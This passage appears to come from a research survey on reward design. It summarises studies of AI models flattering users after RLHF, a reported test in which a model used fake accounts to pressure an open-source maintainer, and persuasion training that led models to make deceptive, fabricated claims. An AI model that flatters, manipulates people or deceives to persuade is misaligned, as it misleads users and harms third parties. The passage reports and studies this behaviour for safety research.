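Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this setup. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in people's preference data carries over into the reward and leads the trained model to agree with its users too readily. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. None of this work tests a penalty on distance from a baseline world, so the recommender simulation by Carroll and colleagues is still the closest evidence.

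*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only on how far they shift beliefs substantially increases misaligned behaviour, because the reward doesn't distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones. Some fabricated claims came from deception and others from the model's ordinary errors. The best results came from telling the model which strategies to use, starting with a stronger model and including alignment in the reward. Together these changes could make even small models better behaved and more persuasive. But this approach still needs a definition of acceptable strategies, because somebody has to decide which ones the reward should favour.
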